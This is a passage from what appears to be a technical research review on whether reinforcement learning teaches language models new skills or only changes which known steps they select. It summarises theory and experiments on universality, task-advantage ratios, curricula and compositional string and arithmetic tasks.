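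They tried three architectures, an attention network, a recurrent network and one that updates a small inner network as it reads, with 30 random initializations of each. When the vectors had 64 dimensions, every run found a code that made the frozen network apply all the rules correctly, though some smaller networks failed. The random network combines the two symbols, since the encoder handles each one separately, but the information about which pair leads to which output comes from the code. The code has 64 numbers for each of 250 symbols (including one that ends the reply), which gives it about 16,000 numbers to satisfy 1,857 rules.

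Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the same decoding procedure is universal even when the neural network is replaced with a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each token from the three before it.

### From "possible" to "adds nothing"

Fixed weights can carry out any computation with the right prompt, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds nothing to the weights. The same is true of random networks, so that reasoning would also show that pretraining adds nothing.

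This criterion is also too easy to satisfy. Running a neural network is itself a computation, so if a base model is universal, some prompt makes it simulate the version of itself that reinforcement learning produces. The obvious prompt would contain the trained version's weights as data, which take up 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters of two bytes each. The existence of such a prompt is no evidence that the base model already had the trained version's skills.

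In all of these demonstrations, people supply the procedure as a program, a table of rules or a trained code. After reinforcement learning, the user supplies only a question. Suppose a base model with weights θ answers question *x* correctly when given a prompt π, producing *M*_θ(π, *x*). The trained model, with weights θ′, must produce the same answer without π, as *M*_θ′(*x*). The change in the weights must therefore supply the information that was in π, either directly or through text that the changed weights lead the model to write.

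This change could be small. If one short prompt made the base model as good as the trained one on every question, training would only need to store the equivalent of a fixed instruction, and claim (c), that training merely reweights an existing computation for selecting steps, would be nearly true. Two earlier results suggest this. Zhang, Lu and colleagues recovered part of the gain by using a fixed opening word, and the 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained can hold about as much information as a dozen tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000.

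However, if each question needs a different prompt, something has to compute the right prompt from the question. Universality doesn't show that the base model's weights contain this computation. If they don't, training has to build it, and (c) is false even if (b) is true and only step selection has shifted.

These results still partly support the view. The Llama 4 result shows that it is possible for a pretrained model to carry out a long, unfamiliar procedure without new weights if its existing weights can look up a rule and copy its output, and if it has enough written steps and suitable outer software. This counters the objection that training must first build new machinery for the procedure.

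From this, Lewandowski and colleagues argue that training improves a model's "programmability", or how easily a prompt can direct it, whereas the model is universal even before training. They interpret a model trained with reinforcement learning as searching for better prompts by itself, since the text it writes directs its later steps. This fits (b) well, but they did no experiments on reinforcement learning. Programmability is also a property of the weights. Llama 4 can follow a rule table because pretraining gave it some mechanism for matching and copying text, which the random networks lack. Reinforcement learning might improve programmability by building more such mechanisms or by making better use of existing ones.

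### When the prompt contains every step

A model can fail at a procedure even when its prompt spells out every step. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and asked for the final value. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and the test set had 55,000 problems. Average first-answer accuracy fell from 63% on problems with 5 steps to 20% on problems with 95 steps.

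A simple accumulation of errors doesn't explain these figures. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps corresponds to an error rate of about 9% per step, and at that rate fewer than one in a thousand of the 95-step procedures would be correct. The averages combine strong and weak models, and easy and hard operations.

All three operations of written composition seem to contribute to the decline:

- *Step execution.* Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where some values exceeded 10¹⁹⁰.
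- *Read-back.* When steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier, accuracy was about 24 points lower than when they used only the most recent value.
- *Step selection.* On longer procedures, models more often skipped steps or stopped early. The share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures. OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model often answered without writing any steps.

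Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, so their figures don't describe the best systems. The figures do show that a model can have a procedure and still fail to carry it out correctly. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), in which models trace simple programs line by line, also found that every model became less accurate as the traces got longer. To fix these failures, training would have to make the model carry out a known procedure more reliably, which may involve more than improving how it chooses steps.

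### Learning to compose from examples

Prompts usually specify much less than this. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out a composition from examples. In one of its nine tasks, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". The prompt contains examples of each operation alone and a few examples of both together, and the model has to apply both to new words, turning "Rich Humble" into "Proud Poor".

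Across 12 open models, adding examples of the combined task to the prompt improved accuracy, but adding examples of the separate skills usually lowered it. The 13-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. Models often applied only one of the two operations, and they did this more often when the prompt included more examples of that operation.

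Writing out intermediate steps did not reliably fix the problem. In one case, a model correctly turned "Grow Respect" into "Shrink Disrespect". It should then have only swapped the words, but it also took their opposites again, which gave "Respect Grow". The model could do both operations and had written the right intermediate result, so its error was in choosing the next step.

Liu and colleagues then labeled the steps by rewriting every example in the same numbered format, with question marks where an example of a single skill had no entry. The labels indicate which skill belongs to which step.

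| Prompt (30 examples per skill, 2 combined) | Mean accuracy of the 12 models |
|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 63.6% |
| Combined examples with intermediate steps | 66.7% |
| All examples with labeled steps | 73.4% |

Intermediate steps without labels lowered the accuracy of five of the 12 models. Adding labels to the steps improved accuracy over unlabeled steps for every model except Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which was already at 92.2%. Since each model's weights are the same in all three conditions, the improvement must come from information in the prompt. This is good evidence that selection can be the bottleneck in a fixed model that has the necessary skills. The experiment includes no frontier models, and most of the 12 were old by 2025. Two of the three newer models gained about 15 points from unlabeled steps alone, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

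### An outer program around the model

Software can do some of the composition. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied harnesses, which are programs that run a model repeatedly and control what text it receives. In their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a long input stays in a programming environment outside the model's context window. The model writes code that inspects parts of the input and passes them to new calls to a language model. Each call handles a short, familiar problem, and the code stores the results.

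Most of their experiments train the model, but they also tested two models on eight long-input benchmarks without training them further. These are the average scores.

| Setup, with no further training | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.5 | 22.6 |
| Pi, an ordinary agent harness | 34.9 | 19.0 |
| Code environment without calls to fresh models | 36.5 | 16.1 |
| RLM | 46.1 | 15.3 |

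For the stronger model, the RLM raised the average score by half without changing the weights. Much of this gain came from one benchmark, a search through about 456 million tokens of documents. The model scored 0 on it without the RLM and 64.8 with it. Excluding that benchmark, the RLM raised the average from 34.8 to 43.4. The weaker model did worse with the RLM. The RLM makes any model universal in a trivial sense, because it can run arbitrary code, but the model still has to write the code and decide how to divide up the problem.

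Training improved that division of the problem. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 example runs, most of which covered only the top-level decisions. Its average score in the RLM rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and the share of runs in which it passed work to another call rose from 43% to 97%.

They also compared putting a strategy in the prompt with training it into the weights, using chains of four problems in which solving each one revealed the next. A good strategy is to solve one problem and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system. The fine-tuned model solved the full chain 55.2% of the time without a hint. A hint to use this strategy lowered that to 47.2%, while further fine-tuning on examples of the strategy raised it to 77.5%. The original Qwen3.8-27B, which was much less reliable on the separate problems, solved the full chain 19.3% of the time without the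 hint, 12.4% with it, and 9.9% after fine-tuning on the examples.

One failed hint doesn't prove that the weights had to change. If the fine-tuned model is universal in the sense that Llama 4 is, some prompt would have worked as well as the additional training. But we can't tell from universality how long that prompt is or how to find it.

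## When can reinforcement learning find the right sequence of known steps?

Reinforcement learning faces a similar search problem. Even if a model can execute every step of a solution, training still has to discover the right sequence from a reward that comes only at the end. Barzilai and colleagues worked out when this search succeeds. They assume the view this report examines, so in their model training adds no new mechanisms and can only change how often the network selects each of its fixed primitives.

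### Which choices the reward favors

In this model, every solution has exactly *S* steps, and each step has one correct primitive. Training samples solutions, discards those with a wrong final answer, and makes every choice of primitive in the remaining ones more probable. This amounts to rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples after each small update.

Let *A* be the event that the model selects a particular primitive at a particular step, and let *V* = 1 mean that the final answer is correct. The task-advantage ratio is

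ρ = P(*V* = 1 | *A*) / P(*V* = 1 | not *A*).

This is the chance of final success if the model selects the primitive at that step, divided by the chance if it selects something else. It depends on the problem and on what the model tends to do at all the other steps, because a correct step adds little to the chance of success if the model usually makes a mistake later.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that one update changes the primitive's score, the number that the network converts into a probability, by the following amount on average:

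ηγ² · P(*A* | *V* = 1) · (1 − P(*A*)) · (1 − 1/ρ).

- ηγ² sets the scale. η is the learning rate, and γ is a constant for how strongly a primitive favors the token it proposes.
- P(*A* | *V* = 1) is the share of successful solutions that contain the choice. Training cannot reinforce a choice that never appears in a success.
- 1 − P(*A*) approaches zero as the model comes to make the choice every time, so learning slows down near the end.
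- 1 − 1/ρ sets the direction. It is positive if the choice makes success more likely, negative if it makes success less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

The last three factors multiply out to P(*A* | *V* = 1) − P(*A*). Training therefore favors whatever is more common in successful attempts than in attempts overall, whether or not it is the correct step.

### A trap in two steps

Barzilai and colleagues give a small example in which this goes wrong. The prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The model takes two steps, and its only primitives are "write 1" and "write 2". The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, accepts "2, 2" only after prompt 1, and rejects mixed answers. Always writing 1 therefore scores 100%, and always writing 2 scores 50%.

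Suppose the model writes 1 with probability *p* at each step. If it writes 1 at one step, it succeeds with probability *p*, because it must also write 1 at the other. If it writes 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2, because it must write 2 at the other step too and have the right prompt. The task-advantage ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which is greater than 1 only if *p* is greater than 1/3.

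| | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after writing 1 at a given step | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success after writing 2 at that step | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Task-advantage ratio for writing 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| How often the model writes 1 in all attempts | 25% | 50% |
| How often it writes 1 in successful attempts | 18% | 67% |
| Accuracy before training | 34% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy after long training | 50% | 100% |

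Accuracy rises in both cases because it is lowest at *p* = 1/3 and training moves *p* further from that value, on whichever side it started. A developer who watched only the reward would see the first model improve while it was using the correct sequence less often.

Whether the model falls into the trap depends on how training handles failures. The calculation assumes that the trainer draws a new prompt after each failed attempt, so prompt 2 becomes rare in the training data. The algorithm as Barzilai and colleagues describe it instead retries each prompt until the model succeeds. Under that rule, half of the training data would always be "1, 1" after prompt 2, and the model would reach full accuracy from any *p* above zero. For GRPO, which compares attempts at the same prompt, the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of 1/4 for large groups. A model that could read the prompt before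 choosing would also avoid the trap, because it could learn separate answers for the two prompts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that a correct chain of thought is more likely than an incorrect one to end in the right answer. From this they prove that GRPO gives correct chains a positive score on average and incorrect chains a negative one, and they conclude that correct chains become steadily more common.

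The two-step example is a counterexample to this last inference. At *p* = 0.2, "1, 1" always succeeds and the other sequences succeed only a third of the time, so the assumption holds. But GRPO makes "1, 1" rarer, because its updates act on individual choices that several sequences share. Every success of "2, 2" makes 2 more likely at both steps.

Wen and colleagues found more encouraging evidence on real mathematics problems. They used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

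### How many updates the search takes

Barzilai and colleagues also prove that training succeeds under a stronger condition. At every step, the correct primitive must have a ratio of at least 1 + α, and every other primitive a ratio below 1. This has to remain true for any set of selection probabilities in which the correct choices are at least as likely as they were at the start. Training then reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε, with high probability, after a number of updates proportional to

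(1 + 1/α) · *S*² · log(*S*/*m*) / *m*²,

where *m* is the smaller of ε and *p*₀, and *p*₀ is the base model's lowest probability of a correct selection at any step.

Doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples the number of updates. Halving *p*₀ also roughly quadruples it if *p*₀ is the smaller of the two quantities. The margin α matters mainly when it is small. The first factor is 2 when α is 1, but 101 when α is 0.01.

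The proof also needs batches whose size grows with *S*², so the total number of successful solutions across all updates grows roughly with *S*⁴. Each success may take many attempts. In the ten-step problem from the first section, the base model makes each correct selection with probability 0.3, and only a perfect sequence succeeds. Because a wrong choice never leads to success, the correct primitives have an infinite ratio, which is the best possible case for the theorem. Even so, the model initially needs about 170,000 attempts to produce one success.

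### Parity, and problems where each step helps

In the parity problem, by contrast, rewards are plentiful but carry almost no information. The prompt contains *d* random bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The model goes through the bits in order, either multiplying its running product by each bit or leaving the product unchanged. It can do both perfectly, but it has to learn from the rewards which bits are in the subset.

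If the model makes the wrong choice for even one bit, its final product is correct half the time by chance. A correct choice at one step therefore helps only if the other *d* − 1 choices are correct too. A base model that chooses at random gets them all right with probability 1/2^(*d*−1), so its chance of success is

- ½ · (1 + 1/2^(*d*−1)) after a correct choice, and
- ½ after a wrong one.

The margin α is therefore 1/2^(*d*−1). With four bits, a correct choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 56.25%. With 30 bits, the margin is about one in 537 million, and the number of updates in the theorem grows accordingly.

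This difficulty comes from the lack of feedback on individual steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) notes that networks can learn parity efficiently from examples that show each running product, but probably need exponentially many examples if they see only the answers.

Barzilai and colleagues contrast parity with problems in which a wrong step does only limited damage. Suppose a wrong selection at step *s* multiplies the chance of success by λ_*s*, a number between 0 and 1. The ratio for the correct primitive is then 1/λ_*s*, however long the chain is. If λ_*s* is 0.5 at every step, the ratio is 2, and the base model would succeed on the ten-step problem about 1.3% of the time instead of six times in a million.

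They argue that ordinary reasoning problems resemble this second case, because language models often reach the right answer despite some bad steps. This is plausible, but they did not measure the ratio in any language model, and they list doing so as an open problem. The ability to recover from mistakes can also be a disadvantage, because it lowers the correct primitive's ratio. If λ is 0.9, wrong steps do little harm, and the ratio is only 1.11.

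*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures how much a model's answer depends on its written steps by cutting off the chain at each token and checking how much the probability of the final answer changes. During reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, this dependence fell in 19 and ended close to zero in 18 for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the chains shrank to vague plans. When the answer doesn't depend on the steps, every task-advantage ratio is close to 1, and an outcome reward can't improve the steps.

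Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, object that outcome rewards give full credit to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. They use a second model to grade the steps, then keep mainly correct answers with well-graded reasoning and incorrect answers with poorly graded reasoning. Training on this selection improved both final accuracy and step quality. In terms of the model above, the filter removes many of the accidental successes that make a bad step look useful.

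### Selection that ignores the problem

As the first section noted, these theorems assume fixed primitives, so they are not evidence that the primitives are in fact fixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives the assumption some support. It concludes that reinforcement learning improved behavior by changing the distribution of outputs and did not reshape the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. This finding covers only one kind of representation, so a model could still learn new computations elsewhere.

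The way the model selects primitives is less realistic. Barzilai and colleagues prove in their appendix that the probability of selecting a primitive depends only on the step number, so it is the same for every text. With the two string functions from the first section, a model has to apply *g* first to compute *f*(*g*("moon")) and *f* first to compute *g*(*f*("moon")). If half of the prompts ask for each order, a model with a fixed schedule can follow the instructions on at most half of them.

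One could avoid this by defining a primitive as "apply the innermost pending function". The framework permits this, because a primitive may depend on the whole text in any way. But the primitive would then contain the computation that reads the problem and decides what to do next. Claim (c), that this computation already exists and training merely reweights it, would be true by assumption.

The model also treats every step number separately, so what it learns about step 3 has no effect on step 4, and it learns nothing about chains longer than *S*. A model that had learned a general procedure would use the same rule at every step.

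### Learning to follow a chain

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that does learn such a rule. In the paper's theoretical analysis, RL trains the attention weights of a transformer, which has to read the prompt to choose its next step.

The prompt lists the arrows of two separate chains of *n* points each, in arbitrary order, and then gives a starting point. The network has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. For example, if the chains are 4→7→2→5 and 1→8→3→6 and the starting point is 7, the network should write 2 and then 5. It stops when it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward only if that end is the correct one. Guessing succeeds half the time. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no network of fixed depth can answer perfectly in one pass for all chain lengths, for the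 same reason as in the card-shuffling problem.

The network has a single simplified attention layer. Before training, it moves forward along an arrow somewhat more often than backward, but it often switches to the other chain. It could learn several behaviors, because even a network that wanders back and forth gets a high reward if it stays on the right chain and eventually reaches the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the network learns to take the direct route if the training data contains easy problems.

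They measure this with the "simplicity mass", the share of training problems that start within a given distance of the end.

- *With easy problems.* Suppose a share *c* of the problems start within some constant distance of the end, and any others start at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length away. After a training time proportional to *n*²/(*c*ε²), every step is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every starting point, including those that never occurred in training.
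- *Without easy problems.* Suppose every problem starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. The network's behavior then stays within ε of where it began for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

The task-advantage ratio helps explain the difference. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that once the network makes a long jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it jumps with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise moves forward. Two steps from the end, a forward step leads to success 95% of the time and a jump 50%, so the ratio is 1.9. Fifty steps from the end, a forward step leads to success only 50.3% of the time, because the network will almost certainly jump later, and the ratio is 1.006. As in parity, half the attempts earn a reward, but the reward gives almost no information about the first step. But the forward rule is the same at every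 distance, so the network can learn it near the end of the chain and apply it far away.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that training is continuous and free of sampling noise, that part of the network is fixed, and that the network can write only points, never the same one twice in a row. Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in experiments with small networks, and the main effects remained. The gap between easy and hard problems in the first theorem seems to be a product of the proof technique, since training worked with problems of intermediate difficulty too.

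They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They tested it only on problems of complexity 15, where complexity reflects how much reasoning a problem takes.

| Complexity of training problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did much better on the test after training only on easier problems than after training on problems like those in the test. A separate experiment held the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems constant, and easy problems still helped. Training only on very easy problems, however, was not enough. Ran-Milo and colleagues say the model completely failed to generalize when trained without easy problems, but that is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 52.9%.

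The theory suggests that training reweights existing mechanisms rather than adding new ones. All points are interchangeable at the start, and training preserves this symmetry. The network's behavior therefore depends on three numbers, which set how strongly it attends to arrows that leave the current point, arrows that enter it and unrelated arrows. Because the network initially prefers forward steps, it already distinguishes these cases before training. Training makes this preference much stronger, which fits claim (c) better than a fixed schedule does, because the choice depends on the text. But this is limited evidence for reweighting, because the theorem assumes the initial preference.

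The network in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* starts without such a preference. Its attention weights are initially zero, so reinforcement learning has to create the routing between single steps. Both networks learn from a final reward, so we cannot infer from their success at learning a sequence whether training strengthened an existing selector or built a new one.

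### From short chains to long ones

The same paper gives a formula for why long chains are hard to learn. In its setting, the learning signal from problems with *L* steps is proportional to

Δ^*L* · (1 − Δ),

where Δ is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. At Δ = 0.5, this is about 0.016 for five steps and 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 45. Short problems can raise Δ until longer ones begin to give a usable signal. If each length in the training data is only a few times the previous one, the longer problems start to improve before the shorter ones stop contributing. If the gap is too large, training stalls.

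Language models learning multiplication show a similar pattern. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. Models trained on a mixture of neighboring lengths learned longer multiplications one after another, but when the mixture had large gaps between lengths, accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. These runs test step selection less directly than the theory does, because reinforcement learning may also have made the models more reliable at the arithmetic in each step.

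Trainers can also make a hard problem easier by showing the model part of the solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a chain of parities in which each result depends on the one before, so ordinary reinforcement learning almost never finds a reward. Its method, AdaBack, first shows the model most of a correct solution and has it complete only the end. Once the model succeeds often enough, AdaBack shows less, until the model can produce the whole sequence. The method requires a correct written solution to start from.

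If a base model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps correctly in 35% of attempts, but 100 steps in only 0.003%. This is a problem for direct training, which needs the base model to have a reasonable chance of success on the full problem. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner can sometimes avoid this requirement by splitting long problems into short blocks. Their algorithm needs the base model to have a reasonable chance of success only on the blocks, which the learner masters first and then combines into longer solutions.

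The proof relies on each block's final state containing everything the next block needs. In the shuffling problem, that state is the current order of the cards. But a step in a written argument may depend on something from many steps earlier, and the theorem does not cover a model that has to look back through its whole chain to find it.

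## What do models that know the separate skills gain from reinforcement learning?

Experimenters can test the claim by teaching a model some simple operations, checking that it can do each one alone, and then using reinforcement learning on problems that combine them. If training only changes which steps the model chooses, the model should get better at combining the operations while its execution of each one stays the same. Yuan and colleagues ran the best-known such experiment and concluded that the model learned new skills. Later experiments with similar tasks have produced conflicting results about what improves and whether the model must see examples of composition first.

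### Training on pairs of functions

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in two stages. In the first stage, they showed it the code of one string function at a time, under a meaningless name such as "func_16", and asked for the function's output on a random string of 3 to 10 characters. They kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. Without the code, the model had to memorize what each named function did.

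The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct final string and prompts that contained only the functions' names. Yuan and colleagues also split the functions into two groups, trained the model on one and tested it on the other, so it got no further practice with the test functions.

After training on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of problems that combined two functions and almost none that combined three or more. Training on pairs raised accuracy on pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never trained on problems with more than two.

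Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions. This is some evidence against a simple version of the selection view, because rejection fine-tuning also makes successful choices more probable. But it doesn't train on failed attempts, and in this experiment it collected new responses only six times, once per round. Reinforcement learning sampled new responses for every batch over hundreds of updates. Either difference might explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

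### Why 90% on each function was not enough

If a model executes each function correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get two functions right 81% of the time and three functions right 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). The model trained on single functions scored far below these figures, so unreliable execution was probably not its main problem.

This calculation assumes that a function is as easy to apply in the third step as it is alone, but some of the functions lengthen their input. If a ten-character string passes through the function that appends its reverse and then through the one that doubles every character, the third function receives 40 characters, far more than in any single-function test.

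He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, derive a bound that shows how much this matters. If a model fails on a share ε of single-step problems, it fails on a composed problem with probability at most *C*ε. Each possible input to a step has a ratio, which is how often it occurs in a complete correct solution divided by how often it occurs in the single-step test. *C* is the largest of these ratios. If the inputs have the same distribution in both cases, *C* equals the number of steps, so a model with a 10% single-step error rate fails on at most 30% of three-step problems. If some inputs are ten times as common in composed problems, *C* can be 30, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it uninformative. The bound also gives no guarantee for inputs that never occur in the single-step test, such as the 40-character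 string.

The types of errors are more informative. Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify responses to problems with three functions. Before training on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the composition and analyzed only one function, and more than 35% misread how the functions fitted together. The proportions were similar after reinforcement learning on single functions and after rejection fine-tuning on pairs. On the interlacing problem from the first section, for example, the model trained on single functions interlaced the strings correctly but used the result as the second function's input instead of attaching that function's output.

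After reinforcement learning on pairs, no responses ignored the composition and 28.1% were correct. The most common failure, at 55%, was now an error in executing a single function. These figures give a rough estimate of how reliably the model executes functions inside a composition. Among responses with the right structure, between 34% and 42% were correct, depending on whether the 55% is a share of all responses or only of the wrong ones. That corresponds to 70–75% per function. Execution does seem to be harder inside a composition than alone, but three steps at 70% would still succeed about a third of the time, whereas the model trained on single functions almost never succeeded. (Training on pairs may also have improved execution on long strings, so the earlier model may have been somewhat worse than 70%.)

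The main gain was therefore in step selection, which supports (a), the claim that training leaves the execution of primitives alone. The results provide less evidence about (b), the claim that read-back also already exists, because the classification has no category for copying the wrong intermediate string. They don't test (c), the claim that even the computation behind the selection already exists. But (c) is worth taking seriously here because all the first-stage examples stopped after one function, so fine-tuning on them may have broken a habit the original Llama model had of working through nested code. Reinforcement learning would then have restored that habit.

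He, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks with data structures, such as lists and search trees. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Training on single operations helped slightly when a problem repeated one operation, and hardly at all when it mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and preserved or improved accuracy on single operations.

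The difference was largest for segment trees, where the model has to build several branches and later merge them. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the single operations, but accuracy on complete trees soon fell to almost zero unless the model had trained on them. To merge branches, a model has to find results from several places in its text, not just the latest one. The gain may therefore have come partly from better read-back, which counts against (b). Even the model trained on complete trees became much less accurate as the trees grew.

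### What carries over to other functions and tasks

The held-out functions provide some of the best behavioral evidence for (a). The second stage of training never used these functions or showed the model what they do, so it could not have taught them. Whatever the model learned about combining the functions used in that stage also worked for the held-out ones.

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the gains transferred to a different task, Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. None of the models had reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model with only basic fine-tuning on strings and Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Adding reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding it on a mixture of single functions and pairs raised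 it to 35%. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown training failed completely.

This result is harder to interpret. Unlike a prompt with nested functions, a Countdown prompt does not specify the order of the steps, so the model cannot be reusing a rule for reading nested functions. It may have learned something broader, such as continuing to work from intermediate results, which could be a new mechanism or an old one that it now uses more often.

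Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found limits to the transfer. They used 24 of the string functions and added ten "routing mechanisms", rules for which earlier results a step takes as input. One rule passes on only the first result, and another joins the first and second. They fine-tuned a model on three-step solutions, then gave it 300 updates of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-step problems. Accuracy on new four-step problems rose from 4.8% to 14.8% with single functions and to 42.6% with three-step problems.

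Kong and colleagues also removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning data. The resulting model did worse on compositions containing those functions than a model that had practiced all 24. Practicing the missing functions on their own did not fix this for deeper problems, but practicing compositions that contained them largely did. The ability to compose therefore depends partly on which functions the model has practiced composing.

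Removing a routing mechanism had a similar effect, and adding short compositions that used it restored most of the lost accuracy. Routing is a form of read-back, so this is fairly direct evidence against (b). A defender of (b) could reply that the model could already find both earlier results and only had to learn when to join them.

One of their results also seems to contradict (a). Reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points. But the fine-tuned model had seen only three-step solutions, and it may have failed on single functions because it didn't stop after one step, which would be a failure of selection.

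### Choosing between two strategies

Krishnamurthy and colleagues built a task where the choice of method is easy to observe. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with symbols such as "e10" in place of the numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a known number and applies a list of operations. For example, starting from 7, "add 3, add 10, multiply by 4" gives 10, then 9, then 3. In an inversion problem, the model gets the result and has to find the starting number.

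A model can work forward through the operations or backward by undoing them. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3 modulo 11, subtracting 1 gives 2, and then subtracting 3 gives the answer, 10. Working backward suits inversion problems like this one, while working forward suits evaluation problems. Either method can be written out for both types, but the calculation is more awkward with the unsuitable one.

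Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five operations. The examples used forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or a random mixture of the two. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems.

| Strategies in the examples | Problem type | Before reinforcement learning | After |
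|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The model that could use both strategies initially picked one at random. Within about 40 updates, it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90% of the training problems evaluation problems, about 90% of its solutions used forward reasoning, and it still solved nearly all the problems. It had learned to match the strategy to the problem rather than just favor one strategy.

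Models with only the unsuitable strategy stayed close to 9% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among 11 answers, so reinforcement learning did not give them the missing strategy. This supports the selection part of (b), and the speed of the change fits (c). Inversion prompts mention an "unknown element", a phrase that a pretrained model very likely already recognizes. Training may only have had to connect that phrase to the choice of strategy, though accuracy figures cannot show whether this happened.

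### Gains from more reliable steps

Selection alone doesn't explain the fourth row of the table. The backward-only model had no other strategy to choose, yet its accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. It must have become better at carrying out its strategy on long problems. Practice on problems with two to five operations lowered its accuracy on the longer ones to 25.6%.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model more reliable at each step can produce what looks like a new ability. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it solves the problem in 16.8% of attempts.

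The experiments tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four algebraic systems presented in unfamiliar notation. In one system, the model adds two groups of three letters letter by letter, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so "A, C, Z" and "B, B, C" give "B, D, B". Reinforcement learning used only problems with one operation, and the test problems had two to five.

Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% in at least one attempt in eight. They solved this subset 60% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues also tested each step separately, supplying the correct intermediate result as input. The product of the step accuracies correlated with accuracy on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. But after training, Llama and Gemma models were worse at some operations they had already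 mastered.

This looks like the reverse of Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single functions barely improved performance on compositions, but the models struggled with different parts of the two tasks. Within each of Wang and colleagues' systems, the model repeatedly applies the same kind of operation, so it has little to choose between, and the models were initially poor at the operations. In Yuan and colleagues' string task, the model already executed single functions well but ignored or misread the structure of the problem.

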